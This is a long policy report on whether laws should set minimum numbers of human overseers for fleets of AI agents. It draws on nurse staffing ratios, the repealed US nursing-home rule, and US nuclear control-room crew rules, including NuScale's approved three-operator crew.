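# Minimum staffing rules for human oversight of AI agents

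## What a staffing rule for AI agents would regulate

A minimum staffing rule for AI agents would legally require an organisation to keep enough people at work to oversee the AI systems it runs. Some places already have such rules for hospital nurses, and China requires at least one remote overseer for every three driverless taxis. The idea is new for software. Whether it could work depends a good deal on what the people who oversee agents do all day, which varies considerably.

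An AI agent is an AI system that carries out a task over many steps, using tools, without a person directing each step. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a report for Australia's industry department, describes this process as a loop. A language model, the kind of system behind a chatbot, generates a plan. Software around the model turns the plan into an action, such as a database search or a payment, and feeds the result back to the model, which generates the next step. A chatbot that gives one answer to one question has no such loop, but self-driving cars do, as Reid and colleagues note. Robotaxis can therefore provide evidence about agents, even though they differ in obvious ways from customer-service programs.

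A fleet is all the agents or autonomous vehicles that one operator runs at the same time. The operator is the organisation that runs the fleet and is accountable for it. A robotaxi operator has to obtain another car to enlarge its fleet, while an operator of software agents only has to start another copy of a program. A software fleet can therefore grow from 50 to 5,000 agents in an afternoon and shrink back by evening, and it is harder to count than a fleet of cars.

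An overseer is a person whose job is to watch, answer, approve, correct or stop agents. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) point out in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* that many agents prompt their own user for approval as they run, which makes it harder to distinguish users from overseers. A programmer with twenty coding agents open is both. A customer who chats with a shop's agent is only a user, because the customer can't see what the agent does behind the conversation or stop it. A staffing rule would mostly cover the people the shop pays to monitor and stop the agent.

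### What overseers do

Take a company that runs 1,000 customer-service agents at once. Each handles one conversation at a time and six an hour, which makes 6,000 conversations an hour in all. (The figures here and below are invented, and they flatter the company: they assume that cases arrive evenly and that nobody takes a break.)

Some of the overseers approve actions in advance. The company might let its agents refund small sums on their own but hold every refund above £100 until a person approves it. If 2% of conversations lead to a large refund, the overseers receive 120 requests an hour. At two minutes per request, handling them takes four people working full time.

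The company can change that figure at any time by moving the threshold. IMDA's *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), guidance from Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority, describes a range of oversight, from a person who approves every action to one who only observes and may audit later. Tencent's coding assistant CodeBuddy, one of the framework's case studies, falls between these extremes. By default, it can read files without approval but needs approval to edit them. That approval lapses at the end of the session, while approval for a shell command (a typed instruction to the computer) can last permanently for a project. Each of these settings affects how many requests overseers receive, even if the number of overseers stays the same.

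Requests also differ in how long they take. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) describes two kinds in Amazon's Bedrock Agents, a service for building agents. In one, the person only confirms the proposed action. In the other, the person takes back control and changes the details or adds missing context before the action goes ahead. A company that switched all its approvals from the first kind to the second might need several times the staff for the same number of requests.

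Other overseers answer escalations, which are cases that an agent or a monitoring system passes to an overseer for a decision, for example because the agent cannot match a customer to an order or the customer threatens to sue. Suppose that 3% of conversations are escalated and each takes ten minutes to sort out. That makes 180 cases an hour, or thirty hours of work, so it takes thirty people, far more than the approvals need. Better agents might halve the number of cases, and a more cautious monitoring system might double it. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) illustrates how wide the range can be with two filters on a coding agent's actions, one of which sends its human reviewer five cases a day and the other five hundred. If each filter serves one agent and one reviewer, the staffing ratio (overseers on duty divided by agents running) is the same for both, but one reviewer has a hundred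 times as many cases.

Watching live activity is by far the most expensive job. If one person can follow ten conversations at once, which is probably an overestimate, the company needs 100 people to follow all 1,000. It could instead have two people watch alarms for the whole fleet, but they would see only what sets off an alarm.

Auditing means checking a sample of finished conversations. A 1% sample is sixty conversations for each hour the fleet runs. At five minutes per conversation, checking them occupies five people, who can do the work the next morning. Unlike the other jobs, auditing doesn't have to grow with the fleet, because the precision of an estimated error rate depends mainly on the size of the sample rather than the size of the fleet. A company that doubled its fleet could keep the same five auditors and know its overall error rate about as well as before, although they would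 catch a smaller share of individual mistakes.

One person with the authority to stop agents and a working switch can halt 1,000 of them as easily as ten. But someone has to be on duty around the clock, which takes about five employees per post.

The company needs 40 people on duty without live watching, a ratio of 1:25, and 140 with it, or about 1:7. Both figures are correct because they cover different jobs, so a lawmaker would have to decide which jobs to include before writing either one into a statute.

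### The forms a rule can take

The simplest rule is a fixed headcount, which requires the same number of people whatever the fleet's size. It suits the stop switch, because one person can serve the whole fleet. A staffing ratio requires more people as the fleet grows. At 1:20, a company with 1,000 agents needs 50 overseers on duty. Tech Policy Press reports that American unions have sponsored bills to keep a human operator in every autonomous commercial truck, a requirement that is both a headcount of one per vehicle and a ratio of 1:1 for the fleet.

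A staffing ratio also caps the number of agents a company can run. Under a 1:20 rule, a company with ten overseers can run at most 200 agents. Lawmakers sometimes restrict the machines directly. Long Beach, California, another of Tech Policy Press's examples, passed an ordinance that limits the number of automated checkout counters in shops.

A law can also require "sufficient" staff without giving a number. The operator then decides what is sufficient, and an authority or a court may disagree later, quite possibly after something has gone wrong. Lawmakers don't have to calculate a ratio, and a careful operator may well employ more people than any ratio would have required, but a careless operator has little to measure its staffing against.

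A performance standard sets a required result, such as an answer to every escalation within 30 seconds, and lets the operator decide how many staff to use. An inspector can time the answers, but timing doesn't show whether they were any good, so such a standard would also need a measure of quality.

Finally, under an approved staffing plan, the operator calculates how many people it needs, submits the calculation to a regulator, and may not start or expand until the regulator accepts it. Inspectors then compare the duty roster with the plan. This approach depends heavily on the regulator's ability to find bad assumptions in the calculation. In the example above, changing the time per escalation from ten minutes to five would reduce the required staff by fifteen, and an outsider might not notice.

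Most of these rules regulate whether people are present or how quickly they respond. Mitchell and colleagues warn that having an overseer does not by itself make oversight reliable, so it is unclear how much a rule requiring people to be present can achieve.

### What the law requires in December 2026

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires human oversight of "high-risk" systems but does not specify how many people must provide it. The Act reserves its strictest duties for this legal category, which covers certain sensitive uses, such as ranking job applicants, and certain regulated products. Providers, the companies that develop these systems or put them on the market, must build them so that people can effectively oversee them in use. According to the European Commission's *Article 14*, the official online text with the amendments of July 2026, those people must be able to understand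 the system's limits, watch for malfunctions, override its output, and halt it safely with a stop button or something similar. Providers must fit these measures to the risk and to the system's autonomy, which suggests that more autonomous agents need more oversight.

The one exception is that nobody may act on a match from a remote biometric identification system (one that recognises faces at a distance, for example) until at least two competent people have separately confirmed it. EU or national lawmakers can waive this requirement for police, migration, border and asylum work where they consider it disproportionate. Because the requirement applies to each match, two people could satisfy it for a network of any size, as long as the matches could wait for them.

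The European Commission's *Article 26* requires deployers, the organisations that use high-risk systems, to assign oversight to people with the right competence, training, authority and support. Deployers must also monitor the system and suspend its use if they have reason to think it presents a risk. The same article preserves their freedom to organise their own resources when they carry out the oversight measures that the provider has specified. An authority seeking to act against an operator with one overseer for 10,000 agents could argue that nobody can effectively oversee that many, or that the overseer plainly lacks support. The operator would reply that the law leaves staffing to the operator. Both arguments have some basis in the text.

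A staffing number could perhaps apply indirectly, because deployers must follow the provider's instructions for use and a provider could include a number in them. It isn't clear how far that number would bind a deployer that is otherwise free to organise its own resources, and the provider has a commercial reason to keep it low.

These duties do not apply yet. An amending regulation on EUR-Lex, the EU's legal database, starts them on 2 December 2027 for the sensitive uses (Annex III of the Act) and 2 August 2028 for the regulated products (Annex I). Systems already on the market before the relevant date will be exempt unless their design changes significantly, but those intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030 even without such a change.

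Many agents will stay outside the rules even after those dates. IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, explains that classification depends on what a system is for and how an organisation uses it, so a chat interface for general questions is classified differently from a system that assesses creditworthiness. The company with 1,000 customer-service agents would probably have no obligations under Articles 14 and 26 as long as its agents handled only refunds and lost parcels. *Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026) argues more generally that the EU adopted the Act before agents came into wide use and that the Act faces significant obstacles in dealing with them.

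The EU's Platform Work Directive comes closer to a staffing rule. It covers companies that organise paid work through an app or website and use automated systems to monitor workers or make decisions about them, as delivery and ride-hailing apps do. Article 10 requires member states to make these platforms provide "sufficient human resources" to oversee automated decisions and evaluate their effects on workers, but it sets no figure or formula for "sufficient". The overseers must have the authority to override a decision, and the platform may not dismiss or discipline them for doing their job.

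Two neighbouring provisions of the directive may do more to determine the headcount. A human must make any decision to restrict, suspend or terminate a worker's account, so a platform that closes more accounts needs more human decisions. When a worker asks for a review of such a decision, the platform must reply in writing within two weeks, which is in effect a performance standard. Member states had until 2 December 2026 to put the directive into national law, so there has been no time to learn what an authority will accept as sufficient. The directive also protects only people who work through platforms, so it does not help a customer whom an agent wrongly refuses a refund.

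*California Governor Gavin Newsom signs 'No Robo Bosses Act'* (Hale, 2026) reports the signing of a law on automated dismissal and discipline. According to *California Leads the Way With New Slate of AI Bills* (Tobey, Carr and Atleson, 2026), the law forbids employers to rely solely on an automated system for these decisions and requires a human to "corroborate" the output when an employer relies on it primarily. The article mentions no cap on how many dismissals one person may corroborate in a day. A draft federal bill, the AI AGENT Act, focuses on consumers. According to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026), providers would owe users the care of an ordinarily prudent person and face limits on using their data for advertising.

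In Singapore's framework for AI agents, IMDA concedes that continuous human oversight of everything agents do becomes "impractical at scale". Its chapter on human oversight gives no staffing number. IMDA advises operators to require human approval for high-stakes, irreversible or unusual actions, and to have the system refuse such an action by default if no overseer can be reached. It also advises them to track how often overseers reject or change what an agent proposes and how long they take to decide, because very few rejections or very fast answers may be signs of rubber-stamping.

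No law, bill or published proposal found up to December 2026 sets a number of overseers for a fleet of software agents, though an obscure one may exist. *This US state wants to let AI set up and run an entire business* (Cawley, 2026) reports the closest plan, which would require a company run by AI to have only one human, however many agents it ran.

There are three main views on what the law should do. The first is that it should set a minimum number of overseers for a fleet of a given size. The second is that the operator should choose the number and prove to a regulator that it is enough. The third is that the law should limit what agents can do and require automated monitoring, without setting staffing levels.

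## The case for a fixed minimum, and its record in hospitals and nursing homes

The best-developed case for a legal staffing minimum comes from American nurses and their unions, who have campaigned for decades to limit how many patients one nurse may have. Hospitals have fought the limits in legislatures and courts, and researchers have measured what happened where the limits became law. The nearest counterpart in automation is the union campaign to require a human operator in every autonomous truck.

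Nursing, like oversight, involves watching for problems. In AFT's *Policies to Achieve Hospital Nurse Staffing Adequacy*, Linda Aiken, a nursing researcher at the University of Pennsylvania and a leading defender of ratios, describes nurses as a hospital's "primary surveillance system" for complications. (AFT is an American union that represents nurses as well as teachers.) She says a nurse with too many patients can't observe each of them often enough, so the nurse notices deterioration late and help arrives late. An overseer with too many agents could fail in the same way.

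### Why nurses want a number

Defenders of ratios often begin with the workloads nurses face when employers are free to set them. Nancy Hagans, a nurse testifying to a US Senate committee for the union National Nurses United in 2023, recalled starting on a surgical floor where each nurse had eighteen patients. Cameron Adams (2025), a psychiatric nurse in Sacramento, often has ten. California limits psychiatric nurses in general hospitals to six patients each, but in spring 2025 it still had no ratio for separate psychiatric hospitals like the one where Adams works, so the employer set the number.

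A fixed minimum is easy to check. A nurse with six patients on a Californian surgical ward is over the legal limit of five, and an inspector can see that by walking round the ward, without judging how the hospital forecasts its workload. Some American states have softer rules. Eight require hospitals to set up staffing committees, usually with at least half the seats for nurses who treat patients, and five require hospitals to publish their staffing levels. Aiken concludes from the research that neither policy does much for staffing on its own.

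A law also binds every competitor. A hospital that employs more nurses than its rivals has to pay for them, but patients can rarely tell which hospital has more. Aiken notes that even the federal government's website for comparing hospitals has no information on nurse staffing. The California Nurses Association (2025) argues that legal minimums are the only way to get consistently safe staffing in all hospitals. Customers of an AI company are in a similar position to patients, since few could find out how many overseers the company employs.

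A legal minimum helps managers argue against staffing cuts. Spetz, Chapman and colleagues (2009), in *Assessing the Impact of California's Nurse Staffing Ratios on Hospitals and Patient Care*, interviewed managers at twelve Californian hospitals. Several nursing executives told them that the law had made it easier to get money for nurses or to avoid budget cuts. The head of oversight at an AI company could likewise tell the finance department that a cut would be illegal, which is a simpler argument than one about the probability of missed errors.

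Defenders also want spare people for emergencies. California's ratios apply at all times, including meal breaks, so a hospital needs more nurses than its average workload suggests. Many of the hospitals in the interviews had created "float pools" of nurses who could cover for colleagues on different wards. *Cost-effectiveness of eliminating hospital understaffing by nursing staff* (2025), a study of 626,313 admissions to English hospitals, found that a patient's risk of death rose by about 8% for each of the first five days on which their ward had fewer registered-nurse hours than its average. Continuous cover might therefore matter, because a hospital could have many such days despite a respectable annual average.

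However, a ratio creates slack only if it is generous. On a ward where every nurse has five patients, nobody is free when a patient suddenly gets worse. An AI company that employed exactly the legal minimum of human overseers for its agents would have the same problem.

### California before and after 2004

California's legislature passed its ratio law in 1999 and left the numbers to the state health department, which held hearings for two years. Two nurses' unions and the hospital association proposed their own ratios. A literature review commissioned by the department found no study that identified an ideal ratio. The limits took effect in January 2004, at six patients per nurse on general medical and surgical wards, with a reduction to five due a year later. Governor Arnold Schwarzenegger's administration suspended the reduction, but a court overturned the suspension, and the limit of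 five took effect in April 2005.

Aiken, Sloane and colleagues (2010), in *Implications of the California Nurse Staffing Mandate for Other States*, compared California with New Jersey and Pennsylvania, which had no mandated ratios. In their 2006 survey of 22,336 hospital nurses, those on medical and surgical wards had an average of 4.8 patients in California, 6.8 in New Jersey and 6.5 in Pennsylvania. They also examined the records of 1.1 million surgical patients. After adjusting for the patients' conditions and each hospital's size, technology and teaching role, they found that each additional patient per nurse was associated with 13% higher odds of death within 30 days in California, 10% in New Jersey and 6% in Pennsylvania. They estimated that with California's average staffing, New Jersey would have had 222 fewer surgical deaths (13.9%) and Pennsylvania 264 fewer (10.6%).

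These figures describe differences in staffing, not the effect of the law. The study has no data from before 2004, and the odds come from comparing hospitals within the same state. Hospitals that employ more nurses may also have better equipment and managers, which could save lives regardless of the number of nurses. Aiken and colleagues acknowledge that they can't establish cause. The same caution applies to forecasts built on this kind of comparison. In the AFT article, Aiken cites one such estimate, that a proposed New York ratio would have prevented 4,370 deaths among elderly patients over two years.

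Cook, Gaynor and colleagues treated California's law as a natural experiment in *The Effect of Hospital Nurse Staffing on Patient Health Outcomes* (2010 working paper; journal article 2012). Some hospitals already met the new standard, while others had to hire. If the extra nurses made patients safer, the hospitals that had to hire should have improved the most.

The 53 hospitals with the heaviest workloads hired more nurses, and their average fell from 7.1 patients per nurse in 2000–2002 to 4.7 in 2005–2006. In the 51 hospitals with the lightest workloads, it stayed at about 3.4. Cook and colleagues then compared "failure to rescue", the proportion of patients with certain serious complications who die. It fell from 17.7% to 15.5% in the hospitals with the heaviest workloads, but it fell further, from 16.0% to 12.7%, in those with the lightest, which had hardly changed their staffing. The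 economists also used each hospital's distance from the required ratio in 2000 to predict how much its staffing would change, and found that the predicted change had no significant effect on deaths.

This is hard to reconcile with Aiken's estimate, in the AFT article, that each additional patient per nurse is associated with a 7% increase in failure to rescue. If that relationship were causal, 2.4 fewer patients per nurse should have improved the failure-to-rescue rate at the worst-staffed hospitals by two or three percentage points more than at the best-staffed ones, but it improved by about one point less. Chance could explain some of the discrepancy, since each group had only about fifty hospitals and Cook and colleagues describe their estimates as imprecise. Spetz and colleagues, who studied 410 Californian hospitals, also found no change in length of stay or harmful incidents that they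 could attribute to the ratios.

### Queensland and Massachusetts

The best evidence for ratios comes from Australia. In July 2016 Queensland introduced them on adult medical and surgical wards in 27 public hospitals, at an average of four patients per nurse by day and seven at night. *Effects of nurse-to-patient ratio legislation on nurse staffing and patient mortality* (McHugh, Aiken and colleagues, 2021) compared these hospitals with 28 others that treated similar patients but had no ratios. It used data from before the change and from two years after it, with more than 230,000 patients in each period.

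The odds of death within 30 days fell by 11% in the hospitals with ratios and rose by 7% in the comparison hospitals, though that rise was within the range of chance. Where each nurse had one fewer patient, the odds of death fell by about 7%, with a plausible range of 1% to 14%. McHugh and colleagues calculated that shorter stays and fewer readmissions saved more than twice what the additional nurses cost. *RN4CAST Australia* (Aiken, McHugh and colleagues, 2021), a presentation of the same study, put the number of deaths avoided at 145.

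The study has weaknesses. Queensland did not choose the 27 hospitals at random. The staffing figures come from surveys that 32% of nurses answered before the change and 27% after it, and only 36 of the 55 hospitals had enough answers for a reliable measure. Still, McHugh and colleagues followed the same hospitals through the change and had a comparison group, so their result is much stronger evidence than a comparison of three states in one year.

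The Massachusetts law covers only intensive care, where it allows each nurse one or two patients depending on how ill they are. *Patient Outcomes After the Introduction of Statewide ICU Nurse Staffing Regulations* (Law, Stevens and colleagues, 2018) compared six teaching hospitals in the state with 114 elsewhere, using about 30,000 Massachusetts admissions in the year before the change and as many in the year after the deadline. Mortality, adjusted for how ill the patients were, followed the same course in Massachusetts as elsewhere, and so did complications.

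The law hardly changed staffing, so patients had little to benefit from. Nurses in the Massachusetts units that reported staffing averaged 1.38 patients before the law, well under the limit of two, and 1.28 afterwards. Units in other states went from 1.35 to 1.31 without a law. Aiken objects in the AFT article that community hospitals, where staffing was more likely to be poor, "were not studied". Law and colleagues did compare death rates in community hospitals over a shorter period and found no difference, though they had no comparable staffing figures for those hospitals.

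### Why the studies disagree

Differences in how much each law changed staffing explain some of the disagreement. A limit of two patients per nurse does little in units where nurses already have 1.4 on average. Aiken reports that intensive-care nurses in New York had 2.5 patients on average and more than four in the worst hospitals, so the same limit could have had a substantial effect there.

The effect of a minimum also depends on what hospitals cut to pay for nurses. In the survey by Aiken and colleagues, 34% of Californian nurses said that their hospital had reduced its use of unlicensed staff, such as nursing assistants, since the law, and 27% reported less support from cleaners, clerks and similar staff. Some managers told Spetz and colleagues that nurses had taken over tasks such as bathing patients. A hospital that replaces an assistant with a nurse improves its ratio without increasing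 its total staff. Cook and colleagues suggest that nurses may improve safety only in combination with other things that good hospitals do, which a ratio doesn't require.

The studies' measurements also differ. Cook and colleagues had to estimate workloads from annual accounts, in which nurses' hours include teaching and administration, and to guess patients' wards from their diagnoses. Such errors can hide a real effect. McHugh and colleagues asked nurses directly how many patients they had and checked deaths against official death records. But I don't think this explains the whole conflict, because Cook's data were good enough to show a large change in staffing.

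Minimum staffing ratios clearly raise staffing in hospitals that previously fell short of them. It is less certain that they save lives. Queensland's results suggest they can, but California's suggest a legal minimum may not be enough on its own.

### Enforcement and waivers in California

California's ratios were easy to check but were hard to enforce for years. Cook and colleagues explain that the state could demand a plan of action from a hospital that violated them but could not impose a fine or a deadline. SEIU Local 121RN (2019), a nurses' union, called the rules "simply paper" and backed a bill for unannounced inspections and penalties. Another union, UNAC/UHCP (2025), celebrated a further law to close loopholes and strengthen enforcement.

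Yet most hospitals complied. In the 2006 survey, 88% of Californian nurses on medical and surgical wards had five patients or fewer on their last shift, compared with 19% in New Jersey. Hospitals may have complied because nurses know the limit and can count their own patients, so they can spot violations themselves. Oregon, which introduced general ratios in 2024, relies on nurses to report missed breaks. A hospital must pay a nurse $200 for a missed break if the nurse files a valid complaint within 60 days. Aiken advises campaigners against complex fines, which she says are expensive to administer and have not proved effective.

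The state can also suspend the minimum. A hospital may apply for "program flexibility", permission to depart from the ordinary staffing rules. The ratios also allow for flexibility in healthcare emergencies, according to Infection Control Today. During the COVID-19 pandemic, California let hospitals give nurses more patients than the ratios normally permit. SEIU Local 121RN (2021) complained that program flexibility let hospitals "operate in the dark" while they cut staff, and the legislature passed a bill that year to make hospitals' requests and the state's approvals public.

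The state had a reason to grant the waivers, since a hospital with no more nurses to call on can comply strictly only by turning sick people away. But the waivers also weaken the argument that a minimum keeps spare people for emergencies, because the state relaxed the minimum in the largest emergency since the law took effect. Regulators in nuclear power and transport grant staffing exemptions too, so anyone drafting rules for AI agents should expect operators to ask for them.

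### The nursing-home rule that never took effect

In May 2024 the Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), the US agency that runs the main public health insurance programmes, set a national staffing minimum for nursing homes. It required 3.48 hours of nursing care per resident per day, including at least 0.55 hours from registered nurses and 2.45 from nurse aides. A home with 100 residents would have needed 348 hours of care a day, or an average of 14 or 15 people on duty at any time. Because a home could meet a daily total while having few staff at night, the rule also required a registered nurse on site around the clock.

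The agency included a process for exempting homes that could not comply. Bloomberg Government's *HHS Moves to Kill Biden-Era Nursing Home Staffing Standards* (2025) reports that Republican-led states and industry associations still sued, calling the rule an existential threat to nursing homes.

In 2025 a federal court in Texas struck down the main staffing requirements. According to the Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services' *Repeal of Minimum Staffing Standards for Long-Term Care Facilities* (2025), the court relied on the major questions doctrine, under which an agency needs clear authority from Congress for decisions of great economic or political importance. A court in Iowa also ruled against the requirements in June. In July Congress barred the agency from enforcing them until 30 September 2034, and in December the agency, by then under the Trump administration, repealed them, effective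 February 2026. Homes went back to an older standard, which requires a registered nurse for at least eight consecutive hours a day and a full-time director of nursing, subject to waivers. The agency never enforced the 2024 numbers, so their history provides no evidence about residents' safety.

The industry objected to the cost of the rule and to the shortage of nurses. A nursing home in a remote area may be unable to recruit enough nurses at any wage it can afford, and if it closes, its residents may have to move far from their families. Tribal organisations told the agency that shortages made compliance impossible for many homes and that closures would remove elders from their communities. The repeal cites a forecast that by 2037 rural areas will have 13% fewer registered nurses than they need, compared with 5% fewer in cities. The exemption process did not reassure these homes, because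 an exemption can be refused or withdrawn and a home that depends on one can't plan very far ahead.

Hospitals make similar arguments. Adam Karlen, a nursing director at Minnesota's Park Nicollet Methodist Hospital (2023), wrote to legislators that fixed ratios would take decisions away from bedside nurses and force hospitals to cut other members of the care team. The Californian survey gives some support to the claim about cuts. Managers in California also complained to Spetz and colleagues that the ratios required too many nurses at night and for patients waiting to go home, but too few for patients with several illnesses.

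Defenders reply that the shortage is mostly of nurses willing to accept the working conditions. Aiken calculates that nearly 200,000 Americans qualify as nurses each year while perhaps 60,000 reach retirement age, and she argues that better staffing would persuade more nurses to stay. National Nurses United's *RNs In Motion* says that no California hospitals closed because of the ratios and that the number of licensed nurses there grew by 84%. Spetz and colleagues also could not link changes in hospitals' finances to the ratios, although some chief executives told them that the cost was hard to absorb. These answers are reasonable for a large state with many nursing schools, but they don't help a remote nursing home that has advertised for a night nurse for a year and had no applicants.

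### From patients to agents

A hospital's number of beds limits how much its need for nurses can rise in a day. Under a rule requiring one overseer for every 20 agents, an operator that went from 50 agents to 5,000 in an afternoon would need 250 overseers instead of three, and no employer can recruit and train that many people in a few hours.

A defender of ratios could answer that the operator should not start the extra agents, because the rule is meant to delay growth until enough people are available to oversee it. This argument is more persuasive for agents than for hospitals. When Californian hospitals ran short of nurses, some emergency patients waited longer and a few hospitals diverted ambulances. If a company can't start another 4,950 agents, the usual result is a delay in refunds or computer code. The argument is weaker for agents that do urgent work, such as answering calls during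 a flood, when demand would jump just as overseers became hard to find.

Agents also differ more than patients do. Patients on a surgical ward vary, but nurses broadly know what care they need. Of two agents built on the same model, one might summarise meetings and the other transfer money, and an operator can turn the first into the second by changing its permissions. A single ratio would require too many overseers for the summaries or too few for the payments.

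Lawmakers could set different ratios for different risks, as California does by allowing two patients per nurse in intensive care and five on a surgical ward. But Aiken warns nursing campaigners against specifying a ratio for every type of unit, because research doesn't yet justify many of the distinctions. A regulator of AI agents would probably have much less evidence for its categories than nursing researchers, who have decades of records on workloads and deaths.

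Defenders can point to California, which chose a minimum that research and negotiation could support rather than wait for an ideal number, and told hospitals to add nurses when patients needed more. Aiken thinks that campaigners for a limit of four patients per nurse may be asking for too much, since regulation should prevent dangerous staffing rather than secure the best. A lawmaker could apply the same reasoning to agents and start with a lenient minimum, such as one overseer for every 1,000. That would stop a company from running 10,000 agents under one person, but it would change little at the many companies already above the minimum, as happened when Massachusetts set a minimum for intensive care.

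Nurses also differ from overseers in that they give medicines and treat patients as well as watching them, so another nurse can help even on a day when nothing goes wrong. An overseer who only reviews an agent's work makes it safer only by catching an error or stopping the agent. Lawmakers therefore can't use even the Queensland result to work out how much safety another overseer would add.

A minimum for AI agents would also go out of date sooner than one for nurses. California's limit of five patients per nurse has lasted since 2005, but a new model can change how often an agent needs help within months. This is a reason to let a regulator set and revise the number instead of fixing it in a statute. In the United States, the nursing-home case shows that this is legally risky without a clear mandate. California's legislature avoided that problem in 1999 by expressly ordering its health department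 to set numerical ratios, and a legislature that wanted a minimum for AI agents could do the same.

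## The case for staffing proved by analysis, and the record of exemptions

A regulator that sets a staffing number usually has less information than the companies it regulates. It could instead require each operator to propose a number and prove that it is enough. The United States has tried both approaches in nuclear power. Its regulator fixed the size of control-room crews in 1983, later developed a method for judging exemption requests, and in 2026 opened a licensing route under which operators propose the crew for each plant. Railways, airlines and shipping companies have also argued over smaller crews, but with less evidence and, at sea, much weaker regulation.

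### Why make the operator prove it

A fixed staffing number becomes outdated when technology changes the work that people do. In an older nuclear plant, a crew member has to read several separate instruments during an emergency to check that the reactor's most important safety functions still work. In a newer design by NuScale, an American developer of small reactors, a computer checks them continuously and shows the result on dedicated displays. A rule that still required someone for the old job would make NuScale's customers pay for a person with little to do. It would also give other designers less reason to automate the check.

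A fixed number can also be too low. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses American reactors, wrote its table of crew sizes for large reactors cooled by ordinary water. According to the NRC's *Interim Staff Guidance Augmenting NUREG-1791* (2026), the table could require too many or too few operators for other kinds of plants. A staffing ratio for AI agents could likewise become too high or too low once a new model changed how often they needed help.

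Companies can also test a crew before they rely on it. A nuclear company can put a crew in a simulator, cause several failures at once and watch how the crew responds. Nursing researchers had to wait for years of death records, and they still disagree about the effect of staffing ratios. An AI company could run something like the simulator test quite cheaply, because it already has the logs, which a regulator would have to ask for. It could replay the escalations from a bad day to its overseers and count how many they handled properly.

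Requiring a company to prove that its staffing is safe also means that missing evidence counts against the company. Under a fixed minimum, it may operate with the minimum staff until somebody shows that this is unsafe.

The obvious objection is that the company runs the tests and saves money if they support a small crew, so it may choose easy scenarios or its best people. The NRC guards against this by demanding a great deal of evidence, so nuclear power shows the approach at close to its best.

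### The control-room table

Before 1979, American rules required only that a nuclear plant have a senior operator on site or on call and one licensed person at the controls. A senior operator is licensed to direct other operators as well as to handle the controls. In March 1979 a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down after the crew misunderstood a fault. The NRC and the industry studied the accident for several years, and in July 1983 the NRC published a rule on crew size.

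The rule, 10 CFR 50.54(m), sets the crew for each shift by the number of reactors and control rooms. A plant with one running reactor needs two senior operators and two operators, while a plant that runs two reactors from a single control room needs two senior operators and three operators. The rule also requires a licensed person at the controls of each reactor that contains fuel.

The NRC also required an engineer on each shift, the shift technical advisor, to help the crew diagnose unusual events. It intended the post to be temporary, until operators had better training and control rooms had better instruments. By 1985 the commissioners had decided the post was worth keeping, although they preferred to combine it with a senior operator's job.

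The table has no row for more than two reactors in one control room. This hardly mattered in 1983, but it is a serious problem for a company that wants to run twelve small reactors from one room, because the clause about the controls could require twelve people at them.

### What the NRC asks for

The NRC's *Guidance for Assessing Exemption Requests* (NUREG-1791, 2005) explains how the agency's staff should judge a request for a different crew. The applicant has to show that its plan would keep the public about as safe as the existing rule does. Reviewers can therefore compare the plan with the rule, and a plant can't justify a smaller crew on cost alone.

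The applicant begins by describing how people and machines will run the plant. It identifies the conditions that would be hardest for the crew and looks at experience from similar plants, or from other industries that have used similar technology. It then decides which functions to give to people and which to automate. Reviewers check that the crew's jobs suit human strengths and avoid human limitations, which rules out designs that automate whatever is easy and leave the crew with the rest.

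The next stage is a task analysis, a list of everything the crew must do and what each task demands. The applicant groups the tasks into jobs and the jobs into shifts. Reviewers look for conflicts between duties. For example, a supervisor who must keep an overall view of the plant may lose it while operating equipment or answering questions from outside the control room. A headcount wouldn't reveal such conflicts. A company whose overseers both approve payments and watch alarms could easily have the same problem.

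Finally, the applicant tests the plan with a crew. The NRC's reviewers look mainly at whether the crew finished its tasks correctly and in time, but they also want measurements of workload and "situation awareness" (how well the operators understand what the plant is doing). A crew may finish everything but be too busy to handle one more fault, or it may work calmly on the wrong problem.

### Twelve reactors and three operators

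In 2015 NuScale proposed that six licensed operators run up to twelve of its reactors, which it calls modules, from one control room. The NRC accepted this after simulator tests. In June 2020 NuScale submitted a plan for a crew of three (two senior operators and one operator) with no shift technical advisor, and the NRC approved it in May 2021. NuScale (2021) published the plan together with the NRC's evaluation, which describes the evidence in detail.

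NuScale wrote three new scenarios for the smaller crew. In the first, one module suffered core damage that the crew could not prevent, to stress the operators. The second combined a serious event on one module with further problems on another. The third affected all the modules at once, and the crew had to follow the shutdown procedure for each one. NuScale also made some of the automation fail.

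NuScale chose the participants from people who had taken part in an earlier test, based on availability and where they lived, without considering how well they had done. Their thirty hours of simulator training covered only three of the twenty events they were tested on. An observer who had not designed the control room took part in the assessment. NRC staff watched recordings of every trial and sent NuScale fifteen questions.

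The crews completed every task except one, an administrative job with no time limit, which they dropped to deal with a fault. NuScale measured workload with a NASA questionnaire on which people rate factors such as mental demand, time pressure and frustration. Average scores for the crew positions ranged from 10 to 28 on a scale from 0 to 100. The highest single score was 80, for a supervisor's frustration in a scenario where the crew could do nothing to save the core. Scores for situation awareness ranged from 90% to 100%.

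These are good results, and better evidence than most industries have for their staffing, but they have limits. The NRC's evaluation mentions only two crews in the third scenario, and other crews might have done worse. The crews also knew they were being tested, so they expected something to go wrong. The NRC treated the low workload as reassuring, but a crew with little to do for months may pay less attention than one that has just entered a simulator. This matters for people who oversee AI agents, because most of their cases may be routine.

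The NRC asked about a difference between the trials and the staffing plan. All three operators were in the control room throughout the trials, but the plan lets one of them be anywhere on the site. NuScale replied that this person would have ample time to return, since its reactors are designed to reach a safe state on their own. The NRC agreed that the difference was not significant. In the accidents that the plant must be designed to withstand, operators don't have to do anything. In rarer and more severe accidents, only two actions matter, and one person can perform either from the control room.

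So the approval depends much more on the reactors than on the crew. NuScale argued that more operators would not improve the chance of completing those two actions, as long as the actions stayed simple. An AI company could not cite this case to justify one overseer for many agents unless its agents also stopped safely when nobody answered. An agent that keeps sending payments when neglected is more like an older reactor, where the crew has to act in time.

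The staffing plan applies only to a plant whose safety analysis relies on no operator action in the accidents it must withstand, and whose two important human actions are easy to recognise. The plant must also keep the displays and alarms that the crews used. The plan is also based on the assumptions that someone outside the control room manages refuelling, that another worker contacts outside agencies in an emergency, and that the three operators don't double as the fire brigade. If any of this changes, the owner has to study the effect on workload before using the plan.

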